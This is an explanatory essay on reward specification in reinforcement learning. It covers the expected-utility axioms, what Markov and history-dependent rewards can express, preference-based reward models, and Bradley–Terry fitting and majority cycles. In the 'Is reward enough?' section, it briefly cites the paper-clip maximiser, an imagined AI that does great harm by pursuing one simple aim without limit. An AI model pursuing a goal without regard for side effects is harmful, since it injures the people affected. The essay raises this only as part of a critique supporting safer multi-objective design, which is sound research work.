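Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup state the theorem for reinforcement learning in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023). Preferences between lotteries over trajectories satisfy all four axioms if and only if ranking the lotteries by the expected total of some reward, which may depend on the whole history, gives the same order as the preferences. The preferences then determine the value of each trajectory except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

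An expected total must satisfy independence. A gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is worth p times the value of A plus (1 − p) times the value of C. Replacing A with B leaves the C term unchanged, so C can't affect which gamble is better. Continuity follows similarly. If A, B and C are worth 10, 4 and 0, a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C is worth exactly as much as B.

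We can also use these break-even points to turn preferences into numbers. If the best outcome has value 1 and the worst has value 0, the value of any other outcome is the chance of getting the best at which a gamble between the best and worst is exactly as good as that outcome. Comparisons involving gambles can therefore show how much better one outcome is than another, which a single comparison between two certain outcomes can't.

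Each of the axioms can be disputed. Completeness rules out being unable to compare two things, which is different from being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses virtues such as justice and mercy that may not be comparable. They defend independence by arguing that anyone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.

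### An unacceptable risk

Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example in which independence fails. Two safe treatments lead to outcomes worth 1 and 2. A lottery with no risk of disaster is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. But a lottery with any probability p > 0 of disaster is worth −e^p, whatever its other outcomes are.

Without any risk, the treatment worth 2 is better than the treatment worth 1. If both carry an added 10 per cent risk of disaster, each is worth −e^0.1, or about −1.11, so they are equally bad. Independence requires the better treatment to stay better, since the added risk is the same in both cases.

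Continuity fails too. It requires some mixture of the better treatment and disaster to be exactly as good as the treatment worth 1. A mixture with no chance of disaster is worth 2, and one with any chance of disaster is worth less than −1, so no mixture is worth exactly 1.

No reward can express this ordering, even one that can depend on the full history. An agent could still follow it, because Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that a best policy exists in cases like this.

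The ordering resembles the view of the doctor who thinks nothing is worth a death, but it has awkward consequences. Real treatments nearly always carry some risk of death. When every option does, the ordering ranks doses only by their chance of death, whatever their effect on the tumour. A reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else would produce the same ranking. The ordering therefore conflicts with expected reward only when some options are completely safe, which makes the conflict less of a practical problem for medicine than it first appears.

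### An aim that only breaks ties

Their other example satisfies independence and violates only continuity. In it, a second aim matters only when two lotteries are exactly equal on the first. Suppose the robot must minimize the chance of scuffing a wall, and may save time only when choosing between routes with the same chance. A clean 6-second trip is then better than a clean 9-second trip, which is better than a 6-second trip with a scuff.

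Continuity requires some mixture of the fast clean trip and the scuffed trip to be exactly as good as the slow clean trip. No such mixture exists, because the fast clean trip is better than the slow one, but adding any chance of a scuff, even one in a billion, makes the mixture worse than the slow trip.

The scuff penalty *w* has the same problem, because the robot accepts any risk below 3/*w*. With a penalty of 3 million, it rejects a risk of one in a million but accepts one in ten million, and only an infinite penalty would make it reject every risk.

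But if the robot has only a few routes, the risks can't be arbitrarily close together, and some large finite penalty puts the routes in the right order. A strict tie-break may also be less attractive than it sounds, because two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal and the robot would hardly ever consider its speed.

### Several aims at once

Tie-breaking is one of many ways to combine aims. Suppose the manager scores routes from 0 to 10 for speed and for quiet. The fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for quiet, the quiet route scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on both. A manager who wants neither score to be very low would choose the compromise.

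A weighted sum of the two rewards never ranks the compromise route first. If the weights add up to 1, the compromise scores 4, while the better of the other two routes scores at least 5. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the ranking of policies that a rule derives from several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too.

They apply this to four rules: tie-breaking, ranking policies by their worst score, counting how many scores reach a minimum, and maximising one score as long as another reaches a minimum. No Markov reward expresses any of them, except in special cases where the rule has no effect, such as when every policy meets the minimum.

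These rules use average scores, which affects how they rank the options. A robot that tosses a coin before each trip to choose between the fast route and the quiet one averages 5 for speed and 5 for quiet. Those averages beat the compromise, although every trip is either loud or slow. If each trip is judged by its worse score instead, the coin-tossing robot gets 0 every time and the compromise gets 4.

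The two versions face different restrictions. Judging each trip separately gives every trajectory a number and averages those numbers, which satisfies all four axioms. It only requires a reward that depends on the trip's history, because the worse score isn't known until the trip is over. Judging the average scores instead can violate the axioms.

Suppose the manager wants the robot to go as fast as possible provided that quiet averages at least 3. Only the compromise qualifies, so the manager prefers it to the fast route. Now suppose a coin toss replaces each route with the quiet route half the time. The compromise mixture averages 2 for speed and 7 for quiet, and the fast mixture averages 5 for each. Both qualify, and the fast mixture is faster, so the manager's preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that limits on averages, which are common in engineering,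 can violate independence.

### Caution and keeping a way back

Many people would rather have 5 points for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually describe this caution by assuming that each extra point is worth less than the one before. If the value of a total is its square root, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

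This kind of caution satisfies all four axioms, so a reward that depends on the agent's history can express it. A Markov reward generally can't, because the reward for a step would have to depend on how many points the agent already has. The first 4 points add 2 to the square root, while the next 5 add only 1. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by an added constant and a positive scale factor, so one total can't be the square root of the other. The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, and the factors used in practice are nearly always higher.

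The result covers all conceivable trajectories, not just those possible in one building. In a known environment where only one path leads to each state, the state determines the whole history, so a suitable Markov reward can exist. But the designer would need a detailed map to write that reward, and the reward might produce different behaviour in other environments.

Another kind of caution is to penalise variation between runs. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 point at random, then chooses whether to take another point. Always taking it gives an average of 1.5 points, with a variance of 0.25. Taking it only after a 0 gives exactly 1 point every time. This steady policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, but the agent can follow it only by remembering its first reward, unless the state includes that reward.

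Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start." The robot doesn't have to go back, but it must not let a door lock behind it. In any one building, a designer could penalize every state with no way back. No single ordinary reward works in every building, because a state that is a trap in one may have an exit in another. Such instructions would be useful for a robot that trains in simulation, since the simulated building may differ from the real one.

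### Seventeen ways to state an objective

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared the Markov reward with 16 alternatives. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of these 17 methods, they proved whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Six of the methods show how varied the gaps in what they can express are.

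| How the designer states the objective | A ranking of policies it can't express |
|---|---|
| A Markov reward, with later rewards discounted | Left-left and right-right above left-right and right-left |
| A Markov reward, averaged over an endless run | One that separates two policies whose runs differ only in the early steps |
| A reward machine, which gives the reward a finite memory | Some rankings in which a tiny change to the policy makes a sudden difference |
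| A logical formula that each trajectory either satisfies or fails | A strict order of three policies when nothing is left to chance |
| Any number for each trajectory, averaged | One that favours at least a 50 per cent chance of some trajectory but gives no credit for more |
| Any number for each policy | Some tie-breaking rankings |

The logical formula can't rank three policies in strict order because it can assign only two values. Giving each trajectory a number can't express the 50 per cent threshold because, if the trajectory earns extra points, a policy with a 90 per cent chance of producing it has a higher expected score than one with a 50 per cent chance.

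The last row is the most surprising, because even a designer who could assign each policy a number independently couldn't reproduce every tie-breaking order. A policy may take an action with any probability, so there can be a continuum of policies. If the first criterion has a continuum of levels, and the tie-breaker ranks a continuum of policies within each level, no assignment of real numbers can preserve the full order.

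Subramani and colleagues argue that no method is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. They proved how the methods compare in expressiveness, but they judged how hard each is to optimise from their knowledge of current techniques and didn't measure it. Some of the expressive power is theoretical, because one of the strongest methods may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which comes to 48 rewards for just four states and three actions. The comparison also leaves out policies that use memory of earlier steps.

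The practical lesson for designers is to choose a method that suits the task. Skalse and Abate, like Subramani and colleagues, point out a difficulty for reward learning, which is that most existing methods fit a Markov reward and so assume that one exists.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". In their view, even a very simple reward could produce complex abilities. They imagine an agent that gets 1 point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a company.

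That claim is about where abilities come from, and it could be true even though no Markov reward expresses the manager's rule about pillars. The counterexamples instead challenge Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which says that expected reward can capture any goal.

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly when it holds. The four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The value of a history is then fixed, and the reward for a step is simply how much that step adds to it. For a Markov reward, they need a fifth axiom. It says that putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, and that this factor depends only on the step. In terms of preferences, if the factor is γ, the step is t and the futures are A and B, then

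a chance 1/(1 + γ) of t followed by A, and otherwise B

must be exactly as good as

a chance 1/(1 + γ) of t followed by B, and otherwise A.

The factor γ acts as the discount, and it may vary from step to step, whereas most systems use a constant. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward with such a discount expresses them. Bowling and colleagues have also written the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

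The pillar example violates the fifth axiom because going left at the second pillar is better than going right after a left at the first, but worse after a right. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove the difference between the two futures, but it can't reverse it.

The counterexamples show what the hypothesis assumes about goals more than they refute it. Bowling and colleagues respond to the finding that people often choose irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. A person with a consistent goal can still make inconsistent choices. To those who want several objectives, they reply that the extra expressiveness requires violating at least one axiom. How much that matters depends on whether the axiom is a requirement of reason or only a convenient assumption, which the theorem doesn't establish. Showing that a manager who limits average noise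 is making a mistake would take a separate argument.

In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object to a single reward on more practical grounds. They see the pebble collector as a version of the paper-clip maximiser, an imagined machine that does great harm by pursuing one simple aim without limit. They argue that an agent should also have aims such as safety and obeying the law, and that these can conflict. A single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as Silver and colleagues had already pointed out, but the compromise route shows that some good trade-offs don't win under any weights. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them can be hard. In their work on preventing side effects, Vamplew and colleagues found that on some problems, tuning an agent to behave safely took much more time and effort with a single reward than with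 several.

A designer could use a more complicated formula to combine the aims into one number. But if the formula depends on final totals, the agent gets no reward until the end of each run, which makes learning slow. The agent also has to track its running totals, and it can be scored only on single runs, not on averages over many. If people's priorities change, it has to learn again from a new reward. Vamplew and colleagues would instead give the agent a separate reward for each aim and a utility function that combines them. Such an agent can learn in advance what to do under many different priorities. It can also explain its choices, for instance that a detour added a few seconds but halved the chance of a collision.

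Their alternative still produces a single number, because the utility function turns the separate totals into one value. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when to combine the aims and who does it, rather than whether to combine them. Both sides also claim to have the more general method. Silver and colleagues argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover the special cases, while Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case of having one objective. Keeping the aims separate usually takes more computation. Far fewer researchers have worked on it, and Vamplew and colleagues estimate that it accounts for less than 1 per cent of research on reinforcement learning.

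## Does learning from preferences remove those limits?

Preferences can describe goals that no reward expresses, and an agent can in principle pursue some of those goals directly. The usual method instead fits a reward model's scores to the comparisons and then maximises the expected score. If the reward model scores whole trajectories, the Markov restriction no longer applies, but the axioms about gambles still do.

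### Planning with an ordering instead of a reward

Colaço Carr and colleagues define a decision problem without a reward, which they call a Direct Preference Process. It has a set of observations and actions, a fixed number of steps, an environment and a preference ordering. The environment gives the probability of each next observation after any history of observations and actions. For a chatbot, the observations are the user's messages, the actions are the chatbot's replies, and the environment describes how the user responds to the conversation so far. The ordering ranks lotteries, or probability distributions, over whole trajectories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can arise, no other policy leads to a better lottery.

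They prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the ordering is complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency, a weaker form of the independence axiom, requires that if A is at least as good as B, then A mixed with some chance of C is at least as good as B mixed with the same chance of C. Independence also requires the converse. Under consistency alone, mixing in C can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it. The theorem doesn't require continuity.

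The doctor who accepts no risk of disaster orders treatments consistently, because adding the same risk to a good treatment and a better one makes them tie. The robot that considers speed only to break ties violates continuity but no other axiom. No reward function can express either ordering, but each has an optimal policy.

The proof works backwards from the end of the run. At the last step, the agent has a finite number of actions, each leading to a lottery, and completeness and transitivity guarantee that one of these lotteries is at least as good as all the others. At earlier steps, an action can lead to several observations with known probabilities, so its lottery is a mixture of the lotteries that follow them. By consistency, replacing each of those with the best lottery available from that point never makes the mixture worse. The agent can therefore compare its actions assuming it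 will act optimally afterwards, and pick the best. Choosing at random between actions only mixes their lotteries, and the mixture can't be better than the best of them.

Suppose the corridor robot must avoid scuffs first and save time second, and must choose between two corridors. In the first, a trolley stands at the bend on half of all days, and the robot sees it only on arrival. If the trolley is there, cutting the corner risks a scuff, so the robot goes wide and takes 9 seconds. Otherwise it can cut the corner safely, which takes 6 seconds. The first corridor therefore takes 7.5 seconds on average, with no scuffs. The second always takes 8 seconds, also with no scuffs, so the robot chooses the first, and this choice doesn't depend on how many seconds a scuff is worth.

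When a reward does express the ordering, this procedure reduces to the Bellman equation, the standard reinforcement learning formula for computing the best policy's value backward from the last step.

### A complete ordering with no best policy

Completeness and transitivity alone are not enough. The counterexample of Colaço Carr and colleagues amounts to a game with a button and a lamp. On each of two turns, the agent either presses the button or does nothing. After each turn, the lamp shows green or red with equal probability, whatever the agent did. More presses are better if it is certain that the agent did nothing on the first turn and the lamp then showed green. In every other case, fewer presses are better. This ordering is complete and transitive because it ranks each lottery by a single number, the expected number of presses, with a plus sign in the first case and a minus sign in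 all others.

At the start, a green lamp isn't certain, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent leaves the button alone and the lamp shows green, green is now certain and pressing becomes better. No policy is optimal at both moments, because planning to press after green makes a policy worse at the start but better once the lamp is green. The ordering isn't consistent, because mixing in a chance of red reverses the preference for pressing.

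This example depends on requiring the policy to be best from every history. An agent that only had to satisfy the ordering at the start could do so by never pressing. The same kind of reversal also occurs with a more ordinary goal. A manager who wants the fastest route that keeps average noise within a limit can reverse a preference when a coin toss mixes in a quiet route. That goal isn't consistent either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an optimal policy for it.

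An agent that is given an ordering can also still need memory. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an agent with limited memory can be optimal only if, whenever it can't tell several histories apart, some action is best in all of them. A robot that must pass two pillars on the same side, but forgets which side it took at the first, doesn't meet this condition, because the right side to take at the second pillar depends on the choice it forgot.

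The theorem requires completeness, so it leaves out people who cannot compare some trajectories. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, allow for this by giving each trajectory several scores. One trajectory is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every score, and two trajectories are incomparable if each does better than the other on some score. They prove that building a set of such scores with as few scores as possible is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

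These results concern whether a best policy exists, given an ordering of all lotteries. They don't show how to learn that ordering from a few thousand answers, which is the problem reward models address.

### What a reward model keeps

A reward model that scores whole trajectories can represent the preference in the two-pillar example. If people choose a same-side trip over a mixed one 88 per cent of the time, the model can match that rate by giving left-left and right-right a score of 2 and the mixed trips a score of 0.

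A reward model that adds up a score for each step can't do this, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Suppose people compare each same-side trip with each mixed trip equally often. Left-left and left-right differ only at the second pillar, so a choice of left-left raises the score for going left there. Right-right and right-left also differ only at the second pillar, and a choice of right-right lowers that score by the same amount. The changes cancel at the first pillar as well. After any number of comparisons, the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair, as if people had no preference. If the data include more comparisons with left-left, the model learns to favour going left. The robot then behaves acceptably, but the model ranks right-right last.

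Scoring whole trajectories doesn't help with risk. The policy still maximises an expected score, and any ordering by expected score satisfies all four axioms, whatever the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. The KL penalty that developers add for language models isn't an expected score, but it depends on how far the policy is from the reference policy, not on how much harm a response does.

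In the doctor's choice between doses, suppose raters prefer a large reduction in the tumour to a small one 73 per cent of the time, and a living patient with a small reduction to a dead patient 99 per cent of the time. The gaps in score are 1 and 4.6, so if death scores 0, the small reduction scores 4.6 and the large one 5.6. A strong dose that kills with probability p, and otherwise brings the large reduction, has an expected score of 5.6 × (1 − p). It scores higher than a safe dose that always brings the small reduction if p is below 1/5.6, or about 18 per cent.

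More careful raters would help surprisingly little. If they picked the dead patient once in a thousand comparisons instead of once in a hundred, the policy would still accept a risk of up to 13 per cent. If they did so once in a million, it would accept up to 7 per cent. If they never did, the gap would grow until something else in the training stopped it. None of these limits reflects how much risk a doctor or patient would take. With any finite penalty for death, the policy will choose the dangerous option if the benefit is large enough or the risk small enough.

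### Single outcomes and lotteries

Part of the problem is that annotators compare single outcomes, such as two clips or two responses. Nobody asks them whether a guaranteed small improvement is better than a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of a large improvement and a 5 per cent chance of death.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons would reveal about a person's reward function. If the person always picks the trajectory with the higher return, the comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories, which doesn't settle choices under risk. For example, values of 0, 1 and 2 for death, a small improvement and a large one give the same order as values of 0, 9 and 10. If the strong dose carries a 30 per cent risk of death and otherwise brings the large improvement,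 it is worth 1.4 on the first set of values, more than the safe dose at 1, but 7 on the second, less than the safe dose at 9. Skalse and colleagues therefore find that error-free comparisons don't provide enough information to find the best policy when chance affects outcomes.

People who make mistakes can reveal more than people who always choose the trajectory they value more. The usual method infers how far apart two trajectories are in value from how often people err when comparing them. This works only if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and people judge each pair many times. Comparisons of lotteries reveal these distances without either condition, provided that the person's preferences satisfy the four axioms.

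Real datasets fall far short of those conditions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that most datasets contain only one judgement for each pair of responses, which can't show how often people would choose one over the other. The reward model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs. Even an accurate frequency shows only how much people agree, not how much the difference matters, as with the typing error and the dangerous dose.

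Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model using only comparisons of single responses. Suppose one model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. Two developers may agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only those comparisons picks the same model for both developers, even though a different model is best for each.

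Their remedy is to ask annotators how much an improvement is worth in money. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparisons. In one test, two simple models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the money amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on comparisons. In ordinary fine-tuning, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often. Training on money amounts did slightly better when the responses differed in substance (47 against 45 per cent) and worse when they differed in style (56 against 67 per cent).

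People stated these amounts but did not have to pay them. The approach also assumes that the developer's preferences satisfy all four axioms, so it measures distances better but still cannot represent a doctor who accepts no risk. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying choices between lotteries in future work. Those choices would reveal the doctor's attitude, because the doctor would reject every gamble that included death. However, a reward model trained on them would still have to give death a finite score.

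Comparisons of single outcomes contain some information about risk. A rater who compares two pieces of medical advice doesn't know how either will turn out, so the choice may reflect the rater's caution, and a reward model can learn from that. But the rater never judges the whole distribution of responses that the policy produces. If a chatbot gives excellent advice 999 times and a dangerous answer once, raters can judge each of the thousand responses, but the training objective combines their judgements by averaging them.

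### A score for a whole history is still a reward

A reward model that scores whole trajectories is still a scalar reward. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem already allows for rewards that depend on the entire history, and a trajectory's score is such a reward, received at the end of the run. A designer could have written a reward by hand that expresses just as much.

The objection is right about expressiveness. Learning from comparisons doesn't by itself remove the Markov restriction, because a reward model that scores single steps is as limited as a handwritten Markov reward. Direct preference optimisation is also limited, because it still relies on one score per response. The advantage of learning is practical. A designer who writes a history-dependent reward has to know which past events matter and how to record them, while a person comparing two trips only has to notice that one looks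 wrong.

Drago and colleagues note that planning is intractable when whole trajectories can be scored arbitrarily. They propose an algorithm that approximates such scores with Markov rewards, and they bound how much worse the resulting policy can be. For robots, researchers have tried a compromise in which the reward model scores each step but can take earlier steps into account.

### Reward models with a memory

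Kaufmann and colleagues list only a few exceptions to the usual assumption of a Markov reward. One, *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), describes a person who watches a trajectory in order and builds up a hidden state, so the same action can receive a different reward depending on what came before. But its models learn from labels for whole trajectories, not from pairwise choices.

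Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied the idea to comparisons. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to score a clip as

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

where H is the number of steps. The reward r for a step depends on that step and everything before it in the clip. The weight w depends on the whole clip, so the model can give more importance to a decisive moment, such as a robot flipping over. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the two clips' scores into a prediction. With two pillars in the clip, r could be 1 at the second pillar for matching the first.

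They compared this model with one that scores each step separately and with a recurrent network, an older design that also remembers earlier steps. The policies learned from fixed collections of recorded behaviour. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with labels from up to 100 crowdworkers, using a later transformer model that processes states and actions separately before combining them. The table gives success rates for the robot arms and scores relative to an expert for the other tasks, and higher is better for both. The two studies used different sets of tasks.

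| Study and tasks | Each step scored separately | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Kim and colleagues: walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Kim and colleagues: robot arms | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues: mazes | 25.6 | not tested | 48.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues: walking and hopping | 60.7 | not tested | 77.4 |
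| Yuan and colleagues: robot arms | 62.7 | not tested | 73.4 |

The gain is largest in the mazes, where the value of a movement depends on which way the robot has been heading. Yuan and colleagues explain that in hopping and walking tasks, a burst of speed may look good at one moment but come just before a fall. On one simple task, closing a window, scoring steps separately did as well as the transformer (75.4 against 74.4 per cent).

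Memory can't be the whole explanation for these gains. The recurrent network also remembers earlier steps, yet it was only slightly better than the simplest model in the mazes and worse with the robot arms. Kim and colleagues also trained their model on answers a computer generated by adding up the task's own Markov reward, and it still did well. They suspect it learned a reward that is easier to optimise. So the benchmark results show that transformers make good reward models, but are weak evidence that a Markov reward couldn't express people's preferences in these tasks.

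A more direct test was to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a double backflip. A reward model for this task has to track how many times the robot has already turned over in the current jump. The transformer learned to do this from 300 comparisons, while the model that scored steps separately failed. This is a single demonstration, but its goal depends on history and has no obvious handwritten reward. Kim and colleagues gave the human answers in their experiments themselves, as Christiano and colleagues had for the original backflip.

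Some restrictions remain in practice. During policy training, the transformer sees only a limited number of recent steps, so it can't compare two pillars that are further apart than that. Kim and colleagues also drop the weights at that stage, so the policy maximises a plain sum of the rewards instead of the weighted sum they fitted to people's choices. On the benchmark tasks, the policy chose each action from the current state alone, so it had no memory of the earlier steps that a history-dependent reward takes into account.

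Another approach gives the reward model an explicit memory. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) learns a reward machine, which tracks progress through a task by moving between a finite number of internal states. It tests this on small grid worlds where an agent has to complete tasks in sequence. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) similarly learns a finite machine that represents how a user ranks goals that unfold over time. It finds that the problem is computationally hard, and leaves the question of which pairs to show people for future work.

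*RLAF* (2025) replaces the person with a finite machine that compares trajectories. The machine ranks one trajectory above another if, for instance, it completes more of the required subtasks, and the agent learns a reward from these comparisons. The resulting policies often outperformed ones trained with a reward machine directly. *RLAF* also proves that the learned policy is nearly optimal for the history-dependent goal if the preferences are consistent, the reward model can represent the goal and the agent explores enough. But someone had to write the task into the machine first, so these experiments test how well an agent learns from such comparisons, not whether people could convey the same goal by comparing trajectories.

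## When does no single score fit the comparisons?

A reward model that scores whole trajectories can take their history into account, but it still gives each one a single number, and no set of numbers fits some sets of comparisons. How often this happens depends on whether the scores must match only the majorities or also the frequencies. Scores match the majorities if the response that more people prefer in each pair gets the higher score. To match the frequencies, as the Bradley–Terry formula requires, the gaps between scores must also reproduce the share of people who preferred it. If 60 out of 100 people prefer A to B, any higher score for A matches the majority, but only a gap of 0.41, the log odds of a 60–40 split, matches the frequency.

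Scores fail to match majority preferences only when those preferences form a cycle, known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* for any set of responses with no exact ties. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A's score would have to be higher than itself. If there is no cycle, one response beats all the others and can have the highest score. The response that beats all the remaining ones can have the next highest, and so on.

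Checking groups of three is enough to find out whether a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a shorter cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Any longer cycle can be reduced to a cycle of three in the same way.

### The loop test

Matching the frequencies is much harder. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test. Bradley–Terry scores match the frequencies if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A.

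The sum has to be zero because each log odds must equal a gap between two scores, and the gaps cancel around a loop:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct the scores by giving one response a score of 0 and finding each other response's score by adding up the log odds along a chain of comparisons between the two. Any chain gives the same score, because two chains with different totals would form a loop with a nonzero sum.

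A majority cycle always fails the test, since every term in its loop is positive. But comparisons can easily fail without a cycle, as in the earlier example of three 73 per cent majorities for the order A, B, C, where the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 rather than 0. With ten responses, the frequencies must satisfy 36 separate conditions, because the scores can freely match only nine of the 45 log odds. Real choices will rarely satisfy all of them exactly, so what matters in practice is the size of the misfit and whether it changes the ranking.

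Many datasets can't reveal a misfit. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, observe that analysts nearly always assume that scores fit without checking. They develop formal tests and prove that these tests have nothing to detect when the comparisons contain no loops. If a developer has people compare just two responses to each prompt, each prompt has only one pair, so no loop can form. The reward model will then fit each prompt's comparison, even if a third response would have exposed a contradiction.

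### A favourite that comes second

When no single score fits the comparisons, a reward model can rank the wrong response first even if the majority preferences are consistent. In an example from Xing, people prefer A to B by about 60 to 40, A to C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 88 to 12. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, but a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first.

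The log odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scores fit exactly. Xing proves that when all the splits are fairly even, the Bradley–Terry fit is close to an ordinary least-squares fit to the log odds. This means choosing the scores that minimise

(r(A) − r(B) − 0.4)² + (r(A) − r(C) − 0.4)² + (r(B) − r(C) − 2.0)²

Only gaps matter, so set r(C) to 0. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to r(A) and r(B) are zero, which gives two equations:

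2r(A) − r(B) = 0.8

2r(B) − r(A) = 1.6

The solution is r(A) = 1.07 and r(B) = 1.33. With equal numbers of comparisons, least squares ranks each response by its average log odds against the others. A averages 0.4 because it wins twice by a small margin, while B averages 0.8 because it loses once by a small margin and wins once by a large one.

The approximation is rough here because a split of 88 to 12 is not very even, but the exact fit gives the same order. Training stops when the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. A wins 60 + 60 = 120 of its 200 comparisons and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 of its 200, so B gets the higher score. The exact gap is 0.12, compared with 0.27 under the approximation.

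| Pair | People's choices | Log odds | Gap between least-squares scores | Exact Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.4 | −0.27 | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.4 | 1.07 | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 2.0 | 1.33 | 75% |

A policy trained to score well on this reward model will favour B, although most people prefer A. More data in the same proportions won't fix this, but the fit would put A first if people compared A with B one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs.

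Replacing the logistic curve with another one wouldn't produce an exact fit either. Fang and colleagues describe a property shared by a wide family of models based on score differences, including Thurstone's. In these models, if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Here A would have to beat C at least 88 per cent of the time, but it does so only 60 per cent of the time.

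Whether ranking B first is a mistake depends on where the frequencies come from. Xing assumes that A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and that people notice some differences more easily than others. Under those assumptions, A is best and the reward model is wrong. But suppose 48 per cent of people rank the responses A, B, C, 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 12 per cent rank them A, C, B. This population produces the same three splits, but 40 per cent of people put A last and only 12 per cent put B last. B also has a slightly better average position than A (1.72 against 1.80), and many would call it a reasonable compromise. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which of these situations applies.

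### Three consistent people and a cycle

Majorities can also form a cycle when nobody's preferences do. Suppose three people rank three responses as follows:

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cleo: C, A, B

Ana and Cleo prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, which is known as the Condorcet paradox.

The log odds for each pair are ln 2, or 0.69, and they sum to 2.08 around the loop. If people compare each pair equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split for every pair, even though people prefer one response two to one in each. If they compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first, C second and B last. That order comes entirely from how often each pair was compared, because the three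 people's preferences haven't changed.

A cycle doesn't always matter for choosing the best response. Liu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which three form a cycle, so no scores can match every majority preference. The fourth is still the clear winner because it beats each of the others, with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 per cent.

### How likely are majority cycles?

With three responses there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among those six and found a cycle in about 6 per cent of them. With more responses, they prove that cycles become almost certain. For n responses and at least three raters,

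probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

If three raters each rank all the responses at random, any particular three responses form a cycle with a probability of 1/18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56 per cent. With 300 responses, which make 100 groups, the chance is 0.3 per cent. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because these figures leave out all the overlapping groups.

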